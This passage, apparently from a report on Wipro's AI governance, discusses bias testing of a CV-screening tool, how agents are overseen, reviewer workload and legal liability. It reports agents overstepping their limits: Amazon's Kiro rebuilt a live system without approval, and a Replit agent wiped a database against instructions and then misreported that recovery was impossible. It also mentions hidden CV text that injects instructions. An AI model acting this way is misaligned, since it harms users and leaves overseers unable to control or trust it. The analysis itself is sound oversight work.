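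Wipro requires documented bias testing before launch for every AI system that makes or influences decisions about people. The Responsible AI Taskforce reviews the results, and nobody may deploy a system with "material bias" until the developers have fixed it. Wipro doesn't publish a threshold for material bias, so whoever runs the test has to choose one.

In this invented example, the team runs the CV tool on 500 past applications:

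| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Men | 300 | 66 | 22% |

One common check is the four-fifths guideline, an American rule of thumb under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The ratio here is 15 ÷ 22, or 0.68, so the tool fails. It would have passed if it had shortlisted 36 women.

Another check is whether the gap could easily be due to chance. The tool shortlisted 96 of the 500 applicants, or 19.2%. If it really selected women and men at the same rate, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, would be:

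√(0.192 × 0.808 × (1/200 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.036

The observed gap of 0.07 is about 1.95 times its standard error. This ratio, known as z, has to reach 1.96 to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. So the tool narrowly passes the significance test but fails the other check.

The pass also depends on which formula the assessor uses. A slightly different one, which estimates the standard error from each group's own rate, gives a z of 2.01, and the tool fails. An assessor who sees the figures before choosing a formula can therefore decide whether the tool passes.

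Even a clear pass would be weak evidence that the tool is fair. If its true long-run rates were 15% and 22%, a test on this many applicants would miss the gap about half the time. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z would be about 2.75, well past the significance threshold, so a team that relied on significance alone could make a pass more likely by testing fewer people.

The four-fifths guideline has the opposite weakness. If a tool shortlists 3 of 20 women and 6 of 30 men, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.75, which fails the 0.8 threshold, but shortlisting one more woman would make the rates equal.

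A reasonable rule would use both checks, and the assessor should write it down before the test. A ratio below 0.8 would put the launch on hold. If the gap were not statistically significant, the team would test more applications before deciding. Under this rule the CV tool has to wait. That may delay the recruiters by a few weeks, but launching a biased tool could deny many women a fair chance at a job.

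A gap doesn't prove that the tool discriminates, because more of the men might have a qualification the job requires. The next step is to compare applicants with similar qualifications. The team should also question the requirements, since years of unbroken employment may be a poor predictor of how well someone writes software. Wipro's rule has no exception for a biased tool, even if the recruiters' own shortlists were more biased.

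The team has to test again after any repair. Berrick found that companies often struggle to tell whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough, partly because some risks have no standard measure and real use differs from the test. Next year's applicants may not resemble last year's, which is one reason to keep monitoring after launch.

Wipro also requires an audit before deployment, but the developers carry it out. They can check that the safeguards work, for instance that recruiters see the CVs the tool ranked low. They are less likely to notice their own mistakes, so someone from outside the project should audit a high-risk tool.

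### Can an assessment stop a project?

Critics of self-assessment worry that it turns into form-filling. A team that has already chosen its tool can describe the risks mildly, promise that a human will check the results, and carry on as planned. Berrick offers some support for this worry, noting that risk managers who call a use very risky may meet resistance, and that senior leaders may tell them to focus on managing the risk instead. Companies also use the assessments to protect themselves, for example from losing intellectual property, which can draw attention away from the people the system affects.

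Sirpa Rautio, who directs the EU's human rights agency, made a more recent criticism in an April speech, *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026* (Rautio, 2026). She said that companies and public administrations rarely have the expertise to assess effects on fundamental rights, even when they want to. She added that they rely heavily on human review, which may not be enough if the system itself is flawed. In the hiring example, a recruiter who checks only the shortlist never sees the 170 women the tool left out. Rautio would keep self-assessment, but thinks it works only alongside well-resourced independent oversight.

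The argument for an assessment is that it creates a record and a point at which someone can stop the project. If the CV tool later turns out to reject women unfairly, the record should show who knew about the gap and who approved the launch. A manager who has to sign may also read the results more carefully. But people can give vague answers if they expect outsiders to read the record. Berrick also does not say how many projects companies dropped or redesigned after an assessment.

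The power to stop a project probably matters more than the record. Several parts of Wipro's policy can stop a project outright, including the prohibited list, the rule on silent contracts and the ban on launching a system with material bias. The bias rule is the most vulnerable to pressure because it depends on judgement and is applied late, when the recruiters have already spent time and money on the tool. Someone who doesn't report to the head of recruitment should therefore set the threshold and decide whether the tool meets it.

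Wipro tells staff to report any pressure to use AI in ways that conflict with the policy. They can go to a manager, the Taskforce, Bartoletti's office or, in confidence, the company's ombudsperson. Wipro also promises not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern turns out to be mistaken.

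## Overseeing AI systems and agents in use

Suppose the CV tool passes its pre-launch tests, and the recruiters then want an AI agent to take over more of the work. The agent would read applications, ask applicants for missing documents, book interviews and update the hiring records. Testing it is harder than testing the ranking, because its actions depend on which emails arrive and on what it has already done. The company can decide before launch what the agent is allowed to do, but it can't foresee everything the agent will do within those limits.

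Bartoletti described the problem to AI Magazine as "chains of micro-decisions that are not individually explainable in any meaningful sense". She wants governance to assess an agent's "behaviour over time" instead. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from one late reply to an applicant, but if the agent takes an average of two days to answer men and five to answer women, something is probably wrong, even if each delay has an innocent explanation.

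Errors can also grow as they pass between agents, as Bartoletti warned in Delhi. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, later agents may treat an earlier mistake as fact and take an irreversible step before anyone reviews the whole chain. One agent might misread a graduation date, a second might mark the applicant as ineligible, and a third might send the rejection.

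Assessing patterns is hard to reconcile with Bartoletti's view that people should learn why a company refused them a loan, because a rejected applicant can't learn the reason from a monthly average. A company can do both only if it keeps decisions like rejection out of the chain and leaves them to a person or to a simple rule it can explain.

### The three-tier framework

Wipro has published a framework for governing agents, which Bartoletti wrote with Anindito De, who heads the company's AI technology services practice, and Josey George V, its director of AI strategy and risk. It groups 14 controls into three tiers and describes each control in about a line. The last column of the table below applies them to the recruitment agent.

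| Tier | Control | What it does | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability criteria | Purpose alignment | Ties the agent's goals to business intent and ethical standards | A goal of filling interview slots quickly, which favours whoever replies first |
| | Human in the loop | Passes decisions to a person when confidence is low or risk is high | A foreign degree the agent can't match to the job requirements |
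| | Agent boundaries | Bars payments and access to personal data without explicit permission | An attempt to open an applicant's medical records |
| Developmental governance | Security by design | Builds in access controls, encryption and privacy | Application files that anyone with the link can open |
| | Ethical alignment | Builds fairness and transparency into the agent's objectives | An objective that takes no account of who gets slower replies |
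| | Role-based access | Restricts sensitive data and connections to other tools | A scheduling agent that can read salaries |
| | Behaviour documentation | Defines what the agent can do and what happens if it fails | An ability to send rejections that nobody had listed |
| | Root-cause analysis | Investigates failures to prevent repeats | A date-format error behind a week of missed interviews |
| Monitoring and validation | Real-time telemetry | Supplies live data for tracing failures | 300 emails in one minute |
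| | Continuous learning | Tracks performance and retrains the agent | More mistakes on new types of degree |
| | Scenario testing | Simulates unusual cases | Hidden text in a CV that instructs the agent to shortlist its author |
| | Optimisation | Refines algorithms and the use of resources | Slow or wasteful steps |
| | Drift monitoring | Detects changes in behaviour | A shortlisting rate for women that falls month by month |
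| | Audit trails | Keeps logs for tracing and responding to incidents | A changed applicant record that nobody can account for |

Drift monitoring and audit trails come closest to what Bartoletti means by behaviour over time. A retrained agent may behave differently from the one the company tested, so the earlier approval may no longer hold. Repeating the bias test after each retraining would be a sensible rule.

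The framework sets no thresholds and names no owner for any control. It also has no separate control for undoing an agent's actions or switching the agent off, although the "fallback protocols" under behaviour documentation might cover both. This gap is surprising because Bartoletti emphasises recovering from agents' mistakes.

A client in Australia asked Bartoletti how to realign an agent that veers from the company's foundational beliefs. She answered that agents may need to monitor each other. A monitoring agent could at least keep pace with the agent it monitors, but the two may miss the same mistake if they run on the same model, and someone would still have to check the monitor's work.

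### What Wipro's own policy covers

The April 2026 policy does not mention agents. Its general rules still apply to them, and it refers to a separate AI Security Policy that may cover them. But Microsoft's *Pioneering AI-Driven Value for the Modern Enterprise* reports that Wipro has already launched more than 100 "key AI Agents" in sales, finance, human resources and other functions.

Some of the general rules don't suit agents well. Wipro expects users to be able to validate what an AI tool produces, which is reasonable for a two-page summary but much less so for an agent's thousands of small actions.

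Developers must repeat their pre-launch audit "at regular intervals", but Wipro doesn't specify the interval. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would take about 180,000 between quarterly audits. The enterprise risk management team must include bias-test results in its audit plan, so a later audit could compare the agent's recent behaviour with its pre-launch results.

Incident reports should arrive sooner. The Chief Information Officer has to report breaches to the Responsible AI Taskforce, with their root cause and the steps taken to limit the damage. Staff must report misuse and unauthorised access as security incidents. But an agent that answers women more slowly might never appear in these reports, because that isn't a security breach.

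A recruiter who noticed the delay could report it through the policy's channels for raising concerns, and the policy protects against retaliation. Of the ordinary controls, these channels are the best for problems that nobody thought to measure. However, Wipro describes them for its staff, and an applicant is at least as likely to notice a missing reply. The company should also give applicants an address for complaints and count the complaints it receives from them.

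### Whether people can keep up

Bartoletti told AI Magazine that agents act "often faster than any human can track", so people often can't oversee them by watching them work. A company can still provide the meaningful human oversight she demands by making agents stop and wait for approval, as she advises product managers to do. The difficulty then is how much staff time it takes to review those actions.

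If the recruitment agent takes 2,000 actions a day and escalates 2% of them, a person has 40 to review. At six minutes each, that takes four hours. If it escalates 10%, the 200 reviews take 20 hours, which would fill eight-hour days for two and a half people. A single reviewer would have 2.4 minutes for each and would probably start approving actions without reading them.

Larger systems are harder to review. Wipro's internal assistant handles 4 million requests a month, according to Microsoft. Most are presumably harmless, but reviewing 2% of them at six minutes each would take 8,000 hours each month, or about 50 people working full-time.

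Even when the workload is manageable, 98% of the agent's actions go ahead without review. The framework's low-confidence trigger would also miss any mistake the agent makes with high confidence. AI Matters (2026), a newsletter for AI researchers, describes an example from December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a defect in a cost-tracking service. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China.

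Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve such changes, but it had never extended that rule to agents. Escalation triggers should therefore depend mainly on the type of action, such as deleting records or rejecting an applicant. An agent's confidence can add actions to the escalation list but shouldn't remove any.

The reviewer also needs to understand what they are being asked to approve. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied researchers who test coding agents in a computational biology laboratory. They found that people can intervene usefully only if they know the agent's limits, can see what it has done and have real control over it. They also warn that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

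There are three main alternatives to reviewing more actions.

**Narrower permissions** work however fast an agent acts, and they take no reviewer's time. If the recruitment agent can't send rejections, it can't reject anyone by mistake, though a recruiter then has to send them. The restriction must be built into the system, because an agent may not follow an instruction. In 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database covering more than 1,200 executives, despite explicit instructions to leave live data alone.

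**Reversible actions** limit the damage. The Replit user recovered the data, although the agent had wrongly told him that recovery wouldn't work. Recruiters could hold outgoing emails for an hour and archive records instead of deleting them. These measures help less when an applicant learns of a mistake after someone else has the job.

**Sampling** finds common errors among the actions that nobody reviewed. Suppose a recruiter spends two hours a day checking 20 of each day's remaining 1,960 actions, and 1% of them are wrong. The chance of finding at least one error is about 18% on the first day (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 98% after 20 working days, or 400 checks. But if only one action in 10,000 is wrong, the same 400 checks have a 4% chance of finding an error, while the agent makes about four errors over those 20 days.

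The company should limit the recruitment agent's permissions and make its actions reversible to guard against rare, serious mistakes, and check samples of its work to catch frequent, smaller ones. The agent can then escalate only the few actions where a person's judgement adds something. One person could handle four hours of escalations and two hours of sampling in a working day.

### Non-delegable responsibility

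When an agent causes harm, Bartoletti wants the organisation that deployed it to answer for it. Under her principle of *non-delegable responsibility*, the organisation can't transfer accountability to the agent, to another organisation in the supply chain or to the user who triggered the action. She told AI Magazine that the organisation "retains responsibility for its foreseeable consequences".

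The Canadian small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* supports her on the first point. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother died, relying on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly suggested that passengers could claim a bereavement fare afterwards. Moffatt asked for $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

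In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", as Barry Sookman (2024) reported, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt received C$812. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and the facts were simple, since one company gave one customer wrong information and the tribunal didn't have to divide the blame between the company and a supplier.

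*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, does raise that question. Job applicants sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software, rather than the employers that used it. They allege that its AI features discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. The court reasoned that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

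The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 it gave applicants preliminary approval to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the court let claims under California law proceed in June 2026. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse the wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

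Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", which puts the responsibility on its customers, whereas Air Canada blamed its software. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. An employer with a good audit trail could check whether the AI scored its own applicants.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two parties. The *provider*, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, which uses it, must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both could therefore break the law over the same incident, for example if the provider built an agent that nobody could stop and the deployer gave its staff no time to stop it.

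These examples conflict with Bartoletti's principle only if it forbids sharing liability, and her word "retains" suggests that it only forbids escaping liability. Under the common law, someone who owes certain duties can hire a contractor to perform them and later recover money from the contractor, but remains liable to the injured person. On this reading, Wipro could demand compensation from a supplier whose agent failed, and an applicant could still hold Wipro responsible. Connecticut has adopted a similar idea for employment. Since October 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

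The word "foreseeable" is a bigger weakness. If nobody can explain an agent's chain of decisions, a company might argue that nobody could have foreseen the result. The principle would then offer the weakest protection against the agents that companies understand least. The principle works better if only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. Amazon may not have expected Kiro to rebuild a live system to fix a defect, but anyone who gives an agent permission to delete things can foresee that it may delete the wrong thing.

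Wipro's policy, by contrast, makes every person who uses, builds or deploys an AI system accountable for its outputs and impacts. This need not contradict Bartoletti, since a company can be accountable to the public and still hold its staff accountable. The policy becomes unfair when a recruiter has to answer for 2,000 actions a day but can review only 40. Passi and Singh warn that people in this position may take the blame for failures that others helped cause. Wipro could prevent this by limiting each person's accountability to what they had the time and authority to check.

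### Human-like agents and over-reliance

Reviewers may also trust the agent too much. Bartoletti warned in AI Magazine that employees who trust an agent as they would a knowledgeable colleague "may override their own judgement". She wants systems to make their nature clear through the interaction itself, without simulating emotions or claiming understanding they can't have.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and analysed results from the 813 who completed an experiment and passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents, which were the same for everyone. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

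Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes. It did matter among those whose companies already listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, as 23% of the surveyed managers reported:

| Outcome in this subgroup | Change with "AI employee" instead of "AI tool" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score, combining errors found and false alarms | Down about 7 points from 44, or 16% |
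| Requests for someone else to review the work | Up 22 points from 50% |
| Share of accountability managers gave themselves | Down about 9 points |
| Share they gave the AI | Up about 8 points |

The subgroup was small. If it made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it had about 190 managers, split among three labels. The paper is also a preliminary draft, so the numbers may change.

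The results support Bartoletti's worry about oversight better than her explanation of it. If managers had simply trusted ALEX-3 like a colleague, their accuracy should also have fallen when they thought a human colleague had written the documents, but it didn't. They also asked for more outside review, which suggests they were passing responsibility to others. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee.

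Evidence on human-like design is weaker. Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an online experiment with 348 people in which giving a panel of AI advisers a human-like presentation did not increase pressure to conform on average, though individuals differed. If a company wants an agent to seem less human, the agent's writing style is the best place to start. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports that style had more effect than a name or photograph on how human an agent seemed.

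Plain language may not be enough if reviewers never learn when the agent was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Without feedback on their answers, people followed an always-wrong adviser 48% of the time. With feedback, they followed it 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an adviser that had been right.

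The company could give its recruiters similar feedback by adding a few known errors to each day's 40 escalated actions, then telling the reviewer which ones they missed. These test errors must never reach a real applicant. A reviewer who approves most of the errors needs fewer actions to review, more time or better information about what the agent did.
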